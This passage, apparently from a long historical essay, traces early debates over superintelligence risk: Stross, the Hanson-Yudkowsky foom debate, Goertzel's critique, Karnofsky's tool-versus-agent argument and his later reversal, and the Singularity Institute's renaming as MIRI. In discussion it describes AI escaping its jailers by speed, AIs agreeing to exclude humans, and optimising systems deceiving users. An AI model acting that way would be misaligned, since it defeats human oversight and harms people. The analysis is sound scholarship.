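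Aaronson aimed his other objection at Vinge's school. He had "real trouble" with the idea that future machines would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. Above a fairly low threshold, every computer can simulate every other, only faster or slower, so we might be able to follow a superhuman mind if it were slowed down enough. That weakens the claim that nobody can foresee anything about such a mind, but it offers little reassurance about safety, because in Vinge's example a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers escapes through speed alone.

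### Would anyone build a machine with a will of its own?

Charles Stross, a British science fiction writer, kept getting emails from readers who assumed from his novel *Accelerando* that he was a zealot for the singularity. His short answer, in *Three arguments against the singularity* (Stross, 2011), was "Santa Claus doesn't exist." His three arguments concern superintelligent AI, mind uploading and the idea that we already live in a simulation, and only the first bears on the risk from AI.

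Stross could not prove that a human-like machine would never rapidly improve itself into something godlike, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would build the human-like machine in the first place. He argued that human intelligence evolved because it helped human bodies survive, whereas people who pay for a machine want useful work from it and will leave out laziness, moods and motives of its own. He expected machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". Society might also restrict the research, as it restricts experiments on embryos, if switching off a conscious program could amount to murder. In Chalmers's terms, Stross proposed two defeaters for the first premise, disinclination and active prevention.

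One reader answered that he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a self-interested AI tomorrow if they could. A more serious problem with Stross's objection is that it concerned a machine that turns on people deliberately. He described an AI that centres its sense of self on its owner and so perceives the owner's needs as its own. He conceded that it might harm its owner by accident, but said it would not do so on purpose. The Singularity Institute feared exactly such accidents. A machine that took on its owner's needs would already have good goals, at least towards its owner. Stross assumed that engineers would know how to build such a machine, which was the problem Yudkowsky was trying to solve.

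Hanson (2011), in *Stross on Singularity*, thought that most thoughtful singularity fans would agree with much of what Stross had written, including his expectation that designers would make machines helpful where they could. Stross had not discussed when AI would arrive, how fast it would improve, or whether the improvement would happen in one place or everywhere. Hanson called the post "a bit of a rant" by someone who plainly did not want to associate with singularity fans but might not disagree with them much. A commenter supported this reading by quoting Stross, who said he was not convinced that the singularity wouldn't happen but was "deathly tired" of a "cheerleader squad" demanding to know when they could upload themselves.

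### Could one project outrun the rest of the world?

Hanson himself expected machines to transform the economy, so when he and Yudkowsky debated the subject in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, they both took superhuman machines for granted. They disagreed about "foom", the possibility that a single AI would improve itself so fast that it overtook everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange.

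Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. His real example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and assembled a team to do it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It had an enormous head start with the most powerful invention of the century, but it did not come to dominate any industry. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

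Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community. In his view, a winner's lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks when competitors can copy one another or share standards. Early life eliminated all its rivals, but the gains from farming and industry were much less lopsided, mainly, he thought, because information had begun to leak more easily. If AI projects leak in the same way, many of them will advance together, and other machines may be able to restrain one that has bad goals. This objection challenges the institute's fifth premise, that a machine may be too capable to correct by the time anyone notices it has the wrong goals.

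Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough. An AI could enlarge its own brain and redesign its own methods, while Engelbart's team still had to think with human brains. He noted that humans are vastly more powerful than chimpanzees with only about four times the brain volume, so a machine that suddenly got a thousand times as much hardware might gain a great deal. He also guessed that an AI's explosive self-improvement would take "less than a week or more than a century". At two billion sequential operations a second, a week allows roughly 10¹⁵ operations and a century or so about 10¹⁹. The range between them is narrow on a scale that runs from the shortest meaningful time in physics to the age of the universe.

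Yudkowsky admitted that this version of the argument was naive. It treats all powers of ten as about equally likely, but an AI that needs new chips, money or experiments has to wait for factories and people, which work at speeds inside the gap. Hanson's historical cases are weak for a different reason, which is that the tools did not do the inventing in any of them. Hanson wanted to rely on growth models that economists had tested for decades, but Yudkowsky replied that they had tested them only on human beings.

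They also disagreed about whether humans would be safe in a world with many AIs. Hanson expected the legal system to protect people, even from machines with very different goals, because machines that robbed humans would endanger their own legal protection. Yudkowsky thought AIs that could inspect one another's programs could easily agree to exclude humans. Neither persuaded the other, and Yudkowsky wrote that by December both felt burned by the conversation.

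### Possible or likely?

In 2010, Ben Goertzel, the institute's former director of research, posted about his own AGI project. Commenters told him they hoped it would fail so that it would not kill everybody, and one compared going ahead to "committing the Holocaust". He replied in an essay that IEET, a futurist think tank, also published. He argued against what he called the "Scary Idea", the view that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably bring about the end of the human race. He had never found a clear argument for this view, so he put one together from four claims.

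1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon come to disregard them.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a sudden runaway improvement, or "hard takeoff", is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it.
4. A hard takeoff from any design that is not provably friendly would probably end badly.

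Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible but was not convinced by the rest. Human values had changed throughout history, and they seemed robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after gradual progress had produced a machine that was obviously as intelligent as a very clever person. He had no strong opinion on the fourth claim and expected experiments with early AGIs to inform one. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but complained that the institute had shown only that this was possible and talked as if it had shown it was likely.

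The complaint is persuasive. In its paper of that year, the institute says that a machine *might* improve itself, that its goals *need not* include human welfare, and that it *may* be too capable to correct. These premises can justify research into the danger, as Goertzel accepted, but not near-certainty of extinction. His argument against the claim that human values are fragile is weaker. People's values drift without disaster, but that is little evidence that a programmer can write them down correctly in the first place, and he called them too "nebulous and fuzzy" to turn into a precise goal.

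Goertzel also used that vagueness against the institute's remedy. He argued that nobody could prove a machine safe without a mathematical definition of safety, and that any proof would depend on current physics, which might change. Instead he proposed to build artificial toddlers, household robots and game characters, study how they behave, develop a theory of AGI ethics from the results, and then decide whether to go on or pause. But a machine with bad goals may behave well while it is weak. Goertzel could answer that a gradual rise would give people time to notice, so much of his dispute with the institute, like Hanson's, depends on how quickly AI would become powerful. The charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky later raised a different objection, that people could build AI as a tool instead of an agent.

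Goertzel's disagreement cannot have been a reaction to futurism. He hoped to become "a transhuman superbeing" and praised the Summits. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), his public debate with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the institute, starts with what the two had in common, including the beliefs that technology could prevent involuntary death and that people could improve themselves by merging with it.

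### Twenty-six commentaries

In 2012, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two issues to Chalmers's paper, with 26 commentaries from authors including nine philosophers and eight AI researchers. In his reply, Chalmers classed about four as agreeing that a singularity was likely, eleven as sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and seven as rejecting the idea outright. Awret, the guest editor, had invited many of the contributors, so these numbers are no guide to academic opinion.

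Chalmers had hoped to force the sceptics to name the premise they rejected, but he found that only three of the seven outright sceptics had engaged with his arguments in detail. There was little discussion of the danger in the commentaries. Three, by Goertzel, Hanson and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, dealt mainly with how to make a singularity turn out well, and six dealt mainly with consciousness or personal identity.

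The AI researcher Drew McDermott made the objection most relevant to the risk. He argued that if each improvement in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the one before (the case where *k* is below 1), the series approaches a limit and never reaches AI++. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as adding at least some fixed amount of intelligence. That answers the formal point, but McDermott's doubt still applies to the premise that each machine can take another step of that size. The philosopher David Thorstad later wrote a paper on the question, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which Harris has summarised.

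Selmer Bringsjord objected that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that exceeds the theoretical limits of ordinary computers. Chalmers answered that intelligence varies enormously within those limits. If human minds fall within them, then so do both a mouse's mind and Einstein's, and nobody has shown that Einstein was close to the highest intelligence those limits allow.

Hanson accepted all three premises but complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because existing trends would produce superintelligence anyway. One trend he cited was the rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade. Chalmers calculated that this yields 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people cleverer than anyone alive, but nothing as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Hanson also cited economic and cultural growth, but Chalmers could find no argument that this growth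 would speed up enough. To reduce conflict between people and machines, Hanson again recommended binding contracts.

McDermott also thought that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war deserved attention more than the singularity did. Chalmers replied that if there were even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave millions to think about the environment.

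### What each objection reached

| Objection | Accelerating change | Intelligence explosion | Misaligned goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity brake (Allen and Greaves) | Undermines the 2045 date | Delays the start; could also lower *k* | Not addressed |
| Centuries or millennia (Aaronson) | Undermines the date | Delays the start | Not addressed |
| All computers are equivalent apart from speed (Aaronson) | Not addressed | Limits how alien the result would be | Not addressed |
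| Nobody wants a wilful machine (Stross) | Not addressed | Denies that anyone will build the first one | Assumes engineers can supply good goals |
| Small teams do not outrun the world (Hanson) | Accepts fast growth | Denies that one project pulls far ahead | Expects law to protect people anyway |
| The danger is possible, not likely (Goertzel) | Not addressed | Doubts a sudden takeoff | Doubts that values are fragile or safety provable |
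| Shrinking improvements (McDermott) | Not addressed | Attacks *k* directly | Not addressed |

Allen, Greaves and Aaronson meant to answer Kurzweil, and their essays did so. But Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute both used the word "singularity", which caused confusion when anyone took these essays as answers to the institute. Aaronson partly did this himself when he gave his doubts about Kurzweil's date as reasons not to spend his life worrying about the singularity in general. One researcher responded to the institute's summary of its case with a critique of Kurzweil. Stross did discuss a machine's motives, but the fans who wrote to him were asking about uploading, and he gave their hopes more space than the danger.

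Hanson and Goertzel, who had both spoken at the Singularity Summit, engaged with the risk argument itself. They knew what the institute believed because they moved in the same circles, and they could not dismiss the argument as futurist fantasy without dismissing their own work. McDermott, an academic, did dismiss it that way, even though he was responding to Chalmers, who had set it out in numbered premises.

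### Forecasts and events

Aaronson's guess has fared worst. In 2026 AI systems write large programs, prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, and do a growing share of AI research. People can still dispute whether these systems are human-level, since they fail at some ordinary professional work, but hardly anyone would now say human-level AI is a millennium away. In 2022 Aaronson took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

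The year 2045 has not arrived, so Allen and Greaves may yet be right about the date. They were wrong that nobody could write the software without a deep scientific understanding of thought. Developers trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and the networks gained general abilities that nobody can yet fully explain. Chalmers had foreseen this when he told another critic, Igor Aleksander, that machine learning might take a route quite unlike human intelligence and need no complete theory of the mind. Growing computing power drove much of the progress, so Kurzweil's hardware curves were a better guide to timing than Yudkowsky allowed.

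AI has not so far made the sudden leap that Yudkowsky described. Much as Hanson expected, it has taken years to cross the range of human ability, several companies have kept pace with one another, and their methods have leaked. But Hanson also expected the machines to be copies of human brains, and no such copies exist. Yudkowsky was describing an AI that improves itself without human help. People still direct the research, so nobody has yet measured *k* under those conditions.

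Stross was right that companies would sell machines that try hard to please. But companies also sell agents that pursue a task for hours on their own, which he thought few customers would want. Researchers study how these systems behave in experiments, roughly as Goertzel recommended. They have found neither the proof of safety that Yudkowsky wanted nor the solid theory of machine ethics that Goertzel hoped would come from such experiments.

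## Why did GiveWell's evaluator reject the Singularity Institute, and why did he change his mind?

Holden Karnofsky had a practical reason to decide whether the warning was sound, because donors kept asking him whether to fund work on it. He and Elie Hassenfeld started the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, and that year he met people who told him about Yudkowsky's ideas. In 2012 he publicly advised against donating to the Singularity Institute. By 2016 he was advocating work on AI risk, and he wrote a long account of how he had changed his mind. He had relied heavily on social evidence, meaning who endorsed the argument and who ignored it.

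Karnofsky had never found the subject ridiculous. In a short GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion". But he didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor. He knew its work only from two blogs and from talking to its president, Michael Vassar, so he planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more.

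Commenters asked whether even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth more than any ordinary charity. Karnofsky replied that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number. He objected to "Pascal's Mugging", in which somebody tells a story with stakes so vast that it seems to justify handing over money, however unlikely the story is. He also noted that the case for charities working on existential risk would sound equally good regardless of the facts about the world or who proposed to do the work. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, who later worked for him, answered that one vote has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, yet nobody considers voting a case of Pascal's Mugging. Karnofsky said the difference was that he could not confidently put the institute's chance of success above any threshold.

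### Google Maps as a model for AGI

In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed the institute with Jaan Tallinn, one of its main donors. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited the transcript together and added the emails that followed. Karnofsky asked why a computer that could predict the results of different actions would have to act on its predictions, when its programmers could make it only report them, as Google Maps shows a route without driving the car.

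Tallinn admitted that he had not considered this case. After some thought he called such a machine unstable, because anyone could connect it to a simple program that keeps asking it what to do next and carries out the answers. He imagined a program that asks which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the machine would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to take control of the world. He didn't see how research on Friendly AI would help with that.

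Dario Amodei, who later became head of the AI company Anthropic, also took part in the conversation. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one quite different from what they expected, and that their attempts to defuse it might set it off.

A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky turned the Google Maps idea into a general distinction between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve some goal, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to the user. Google Maps wouldn't trick a driver who prefers another road, because the program isn't designed to bring about a particular journey.

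Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software worked as a tool or could easily be made to, so he expected AGI to work that way too. A tool-AGI could also help researchers study Friendliness, and they could use it to test a set of goals before giving those goals to an agent. He was bothered that the institute had published almost nothing on why AGI would have to be an agent. Some of its supporters had told him that a team racing for power would build an agent anyway. He answered that such a team would already be ignoring ordinary caution and was unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the world would need security measures against reckless builders more than it needed the theory.

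### A proof that nobody can test

Karnofsky also doubted that the institute's remedy would work. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent if the institute designed a Friendly agent and switched it on, even if it had an apparently airtight argument that the agent was safe and had asked a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check it.

He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. He borrowed a comparison from Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who had pointed out that even after decades of practice, cryptographers sometimes prove a system secure and later discover that the proof, or its definition of security, was wrong. The designers of a Friendly agent could go wrong in more ways. They might state their values badly, state them well and find that the values themselves lead to disaster, or give the machine good values and a faulty picture of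 the world. Karnofsky's underlying intuition was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute's scenario was too specific. Its theory would matter only if AGI arrived suddenly and in a form that the theory fitted. Before then, specialised programs might improve so much that people could think about the problem far better than they could in 2012. He had told Tallinn that some of the institute's work was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. Friendliness might also come with intelligence, since programmers usually judge how clever a program is by how well it helps people. He thought it over 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless.

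He concluded that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that if it had one, it would increase the danger by encouraging people to build agents. He listed separately the more familiar objections that AGI might be far away, might be less powerful than the institute supposed, or might bargain with people rather than attack them. He wrote that if those had been the only problems, he would have found the case strong enough to invest in, so the doubts about timing that Allen, Greaves and Aaronson had raised would not alone have made him reject the institute.

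### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) accepted that a planning tool might prove to be the best design. But he denied that the design was obvious or simple, and said he would need mostly the same team to build it.

Google Maps can search an accurate map with standard methods, but a machine that makes plans about the whole world cannot check every possible action, so it needs clever shortcuts. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that improved on their solution would have to do original computer science.

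It would also have to explain its answers. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, which no player can read. If programmers try to fix this by rewarding explanations that people understand, or predictions that come true, the machine again has something to maximise. Yudkowsky took an example from another LessWrong commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that he will certainly die of it soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

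Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky had also misjudged ordinary software. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares within microseconds, because asking a person would be too slow. Karnofsky had put the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent, and Yudkowsky asked how he could tell in advance that a hundred careful experts would miss something. He agreed that most goals that look sensible at first would lead a machine to kill everyone, even if somebody had proved that it would keep those goals. But he argued that human values are only finitely complicated, so people could in principle get them right.

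Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, added that if tools are no safer than agents, the difficulty of building a Friendly agent is no reason to stop trying, because a difficult remedy is better than none. Karnofsky's case that the institute was making things worse therefore depended on the distinction between tools and agents.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky continued the argument in the comments, but neither changed his position. Karnofsky proposed a procedure based on AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. A program would calculate AIXI's best plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about it, and people would adjust the program until its plans looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, using every possible program at once, so its plans contain nothing that a person could recognise as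 a house or a human being. Karnofsky pointed out that developers had often built readable displays for programs whose calculations nobody could follow. Yudkowsky called such arguments "reference class tennis", in which each player picks the past cases that favour their own side.

Developers have since built general-purpose systems that answer questions and leave the decisions to the user, which is close to what Karnofsky expected. But they have also turned the same systems into agents, largely by running them in a loop with access to other software, as Tallinn warned someone would. Karnofsky also hoped that people could inspect a tool's reasoning, but neural networks have proved hard to interpret.

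### Distrust of the organisation

Karnofsky spent the second half of his post on the people at the institute. He knew this might look mean-spirited, but the institute was attempting something new, so he couldn't judge it by how well the same work had gone elsewhere.

Karnofsky thought that an organisation with such important claims should have won more impressive endorsements if it had argued them well. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had watched both men speak at Singularity Summits and suspected that they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which would be odd for someone who expected AGI to be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think that safety would come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky agreed with what he had heard from both of them. He guessed that they supported the institute for the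 sake of the Summit, or to promote ambitious technology. So although the famous futurists helped the institute draw an audience, their support did little to persuade him. He said a clear statement from either would have shifted his view somewhat.

The institute's achievements also seemed small to Karnofsky for a group that hoped to solve Friendliness before anyone else built AGI. He had suggested that it test its abilities by developing something useful and harmless along the way, preferably something it could sell. Instead, its staff seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training. Its supporters often implied that they were more rational than other people, but he saw no good evidence for this. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and enjoyed them, but he compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which don't show that their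 author can play. He feared that people who believed they were unusually rational would blame any rejection on their critics' poor reasoning and neglect to improve their own.

Karnofsky was also concerned about a 2009 theft of $118,803, which was 22 per cent of the institute's $541,080 budget that year. The theft suggested to him a serious failure in hiring or financial controls, and he had seen no satisfactory public explanation. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund for later use, because he thought withholding it would probably help the institute's mission more than donating would.

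Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, wrote that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or mistaken but not yet answered in clear writing. He put the argument about tools in the second group. In the comments he was harsher. He said he could have found the improvements he had introduced, a donor database, a strategic plan and proper tracking of expenses, in *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he took over and phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. Although the institute's supporters prided themselves on being rational, he blamed these failures on "a gap in general rationality" rather than a shortage of money.

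In a longer reply that July, Muehlhauser agreed that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them. He reported that it had won court judgments against two people over the theft and recovered several thousand dollars. He rejected the charge that the scenario was too specific. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that research could improve the odds of a good outcome, whether or not AI arrived in a sudden jump. Karnofsky answered that the broader the institute made its mission, the more a donor would have to trust its staff. Broadening the mission thus strengthened the case for worrying about AI but made donations to the institute harder to justify.

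### How he had read the experts' silence

In September 2016, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from sceptic to advocate. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell. He gave the details in a longer personal document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

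He wrote that until 2011 he had felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas. He treated the lack of endorsements from people with relevant expertise as the most important fact about the institute, and he interpreted it the same way when many people he spoke to called its views "wacky" or "silly". He assumed that every important topic has experts, and that experts who ignore a claim usually have strong objections they haven't bothered to publish. He then tried to identify those objections. Friends in technical fields found the idea of AI as a tool intuitive, and the institute's supporters had no good answer to it. He decided that this argument probably explained why experts stayed away.

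Readers of the 2012 post could not have known that the missing endorsements had come first in his thinking, or that the argument about tools appealed to him partly because it explained them. In the post, the argument about tools took up thousands of words, and the missing endorsements appeared much later, as evidence that the institute argued badly. A sceptic can thus object to an argument in detail and in good faith, even when much of their confidence comes from the argument's reputation.

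Some of the institute's supporters thought Karnofsky had rejected it because of an "absurdity heuristic", an emotional resistance to anything far from conventional wisdom. He granted that this might have been a factor, even a major one, but he had known he might be biased in this way and had thought hard about it at the time. His conscious reason was that startling conclusions, thin arguments and a lack of practical achievement seemed a bad combination. When he tried such arguments on friends, they generally found them crazy in a way that was hard to refute. He even distrusted his own liking for the community, because he suspected that he and its members were too impressed by arguments in a style they enjoyed.

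He also considered whether he had wanted to avoid associating with low-status people, and said it didn't feel that way. Introspection can't settle this, but his 2010 post supports him. Someone who mainly feared for his reputation would hardly have complained in public that others laughed at the subject, then encouraged readers to join him at a Singularity Summit.

### What changed his mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He learned that his friends' colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, and that they did not necessarily have a concrete reason for dismissing the risk. In June 2014 he wrote that the lack of activity on AI risk probably did not come from justified confidence.

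The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that year surprised him most, because he had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack a book whose message was so close to the institute's. He found the published criticisms unconvincing and heard that many of the book's points were new to people in the field. He saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools, so it could hardly explain their earlier silence. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 convinced him that researchers had no strong unstated objections. He now believed that no academic field specialised in the question, and it wasn't clear to him that anyone had thought about it more than Bostrom and some of the institute's staff.

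Other developments also helped change his mind. Progress in deep learning and in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding success, made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools and that their reasoning would be hard to inspect. He read more history and found more thinkers than he expected who had been right about important matters through reasoning alone, such as Jeremy Bentham, who argued for women's equality and against slavery. As he got to know the institute's supporters better, he found that the leading ones did not rely on tiny probabilities. He shared a house with Beckstead and acknowledged that his social circle had played a minor part. A sceptic could say that he had only replaced one set of social evidence with another.

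### What silence is worth

Bayes's rule shows why it mattered whether the experts had looked into AI risk. The rule updates the probability of a claim by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not Karnofsky's. Suppose an outsider gives a 20 per cent chance to the claim that AI risk deserves serious work, and then notices that no experts endorse it.

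If experts have examined the claim, they would probably endorse it if it were true, so the chance of silence is only 0.2. If it is false, the chance of silence is 0.95. The outsider's new probability is

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 5 per cent.

If experts have not examined the claim, or would keep quiet about it anyway, then silence is likely even if the claim is true. With a chance of 0.9 in place of 0.2, the result is

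(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.94 ≈ 19 per cent.

An outsider who thinks these two situations equally likely should use the average, 0.55, and ends up at about 13 per cent.

Learning that the experts hadn't looked at the argument would return the outsider's estimate from 5 per cent to its starting point of 19, but no higher. To become an advocate, Karnofsky also needed evidence that the argument could survive scrutiny. Suppose researchers read it and produce no strong objection. If the chance of this is 0.8 when the claim is true and 0.3 when it is false, the outsider's estimate rises from 19 per cent to about 39. By Karnofsky's account, conversations in San Francisco persuaded him that the experts' silence meant little, and the response to Bostrom's book then gave him a positive reason to believe the claim.

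Deferring to experts' silence is reasonable when the question falls within their field, people in that field have examined it, and they lose nothing by speaking up. Physicists don't refute every perpetual-motion machine in writing, but any physicist could explain in a few minutes why one won't work. AI risk in 2012 did not meet these conditions well. The AAAI panel had examined it and was sceptical, which counts for more than silence, but the panel published hardly any reasons. Some of the experts Kruel approached were also unwilling to give their views in public.

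An outsider can easily find out what experts' silence about an argument means by asking a few of them for their best objection. If they independently give the same specific answer, the outsider has good reason to defer to them. If the argument is new to them, their silence is very little evidence about whether it is right.

Karnofsky had also treated the institute's wacky reputation and its lack of endorsements as two signs of the same hidden objections. If researchers kept away because of the reputation, he had counted one piece of evidence twice. The institute's ties to futurism could have hurt it in this way even with an evaluator who did not mind futurists. However, he did not blame futurism for researchers' fear of seeming unserious, and their field's own history of broken promises gave them reason to be cautious.

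### What he did not take back

Karnofsky changed his mind about the problem more than about the institute as it had been in 2012. He wrote in the Open Philanthropy document that the institute had since improved its operations and addressed some of his criticisms, particularly its lack of focus, but he did not withdraw the criticisms. Many of the institute's supporters now belonged to effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible, and he still objected to some of its people and organisations. He thought that it was too early to tell how much these organisations had achieved, and that much of the movement still paid too little attention to testing ideas in practice.

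Karnofsky also kept some distance from the institute's framing. He said in *conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) that the right thing to be interested in was global catastrophic risks, a broader category that includes disasters humanity would survive. In 2016 he still saw some potential in tools and still rejected the argument that an infinitesimal chance of success justifies a donation. He thought that people with little time to investigate could reasonably keep giving to GiveWell's recommended charities.

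## How did the organisations distance themselves from futurism?

In June 2012, a few weeks after Karnofsky advised donors not to support the Singularity Institute, its executive director asked LessWrong readers to suggest another name. To explain why, Muehlhauser (2012), in *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, described a potential supporter who had found the institute's website and sent its short summary of the case to an AI researcher to find out whether the mission was worth caring about. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's growth curves, apparently without reading the summary, which did not mention accelerating change.

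Muehlhauser wrote that "singularity" used to mean an intelligence explosion or the arrival of machine superintelligence, but that most people now took it to mean accelerating change, which he blamed on the success of Kurzweil's 2005 book. A friend in Britain never used the word when discussing AI risk, because the people he knew thought Kurzweil's version "a bit mental". Muehlhauser offered four alternative names to start with: the Center for AI Safety, the I.J. Good Institute, Beneficial Architectures Research and A.I. Impacts Research. He said that the idea of changing the name was not originally his and that the institute almost certainly would not do so within a year, but it changed its name in seven months.

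### What the old name was worth

One reader knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute out of hand because of its name. Another thought that a famous researcher or donor might support the work but not want to be linked with the singularity, and advised choosing a name that people would be happy to mention to their families at dinner. A third pointed out that explaining the different meanings of "singularity" did not help much, because to someone who already found the idea silly, the explanation sounded like a doctrinal squabble among the same loony people.

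Other readers thought the name was an asset. One pointed out that people curious about Kurzweil's singularity naturally came across the institute, and that some of them were clever and comfortable with strange ideas. This reader suggested leaving the old name to the Summit and starting a new organisation for AI risk. Someone replied that the institute needed the Summit's revenue, although the Summit had contributed little after costs. The name had also impressed one of the institute's harshest critics for a while, because he confused Yudkowsky with Kurzweil and credited Yudkowsky with writing character-recognition software.

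One reader objected that the institute was considering an expensive and risky name change based on "mere anecdote". The AI researcher may have skimmed the summary after all, and its first paragraph described an AI that would "snowball" through "a cascade of self-improvements", which a hurried reader could easily take for accelerating change. Adding a line about safe AI under the logo would have been cheaper. The objection is fair, because nobody had measured how many supporters the institute had lost because of its name. But the institute was unlikely to hear about most of these losses, since people put off by a name don't usually write in to say so.

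Another reader asked whether the prestigious academic would have been persuaded if he had read further, and thought many of the institute's premises were more far-fetched than the singularity. A new name could get people to read the summary, but they would still have to find the argument convincing.

### Selling "Singularity"

In 2012 the institute's three main activities were research, rationality training and the Summit. By the end of the year it had given up the training and sold the Summit. It had also asked LessWrong readers to help name the training body, in *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!*, which described plans for exercises, bootcamps and an annual conference. A reader suggested "Center for Applied Rationality", and by December the centre was a separate organisation with its own fundraiser.

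Singularity University made an offer for the Summit in mid-2012, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. On 6 December, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the conference, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web domain singularity.org, which the institute had been using only since July. It planned a larger Summit covering subjects from energy to entrepreneurship. Muehlhauser said in the announcement that the meaning of "singularity" had "broadened" since 2000, and that the institute would change its name to prevent confusion between the two organisations. The announcement's short history of the Summit named Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders and did not mention Yudkowsky.

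The deal presumably accounts for most of the asset sales in the institute's 2012 tax return. The institute set most of the money aside for a "Friendly AI team". In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that twelve years of building a movement had produced enough supporters, and declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research".

On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI said it had agreed to the change to avoid confusion with the university, and had chosen the new name after market research. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and that the name should be very general because an organisation's activities can change. MIRI cited the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory as models.

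*The Singularity Wars* says that parts of the software industry had treated "artificial intelligence" as taboo since the AI winter of the early 1990s. Few people used "machine intelligence", so it had no such reputation, and adopting it let the institute drop two embarrassing terms at once.

### Confusion or embarrassment?

Good evidence supports the official reason as the immediate cause. Once Singularity University owned the brand, the institute needed another name, whatever anyone thought of Kurzweil. People outside the two organisations did confuse them.

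But the sale does not explain why the institute was willing to give up its name. Muehlhauser's post offers a motive. In it he complained about Kurzweil's curves but did not mention the university. The post and the university's offer both date from mid-2012, so the offer may have prompted the post. However, MIRI later said that it would have kept running the Summit, its largest futurist event, if the university had not bought it. This suggests that MIRI was not desperate to escape futurism.

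The sale made a new name necessary, but reputation probably mattered most in choosing it, because MIRI wanted to attract researchers. Its market research was about whether researchers would feel comfortable working there, which is a question about reputation even though the official statement did not present it as one. There is no good evidence that MIRI would have renamed itself in 2013 without a buyer.

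### Mathematics in place of outreach

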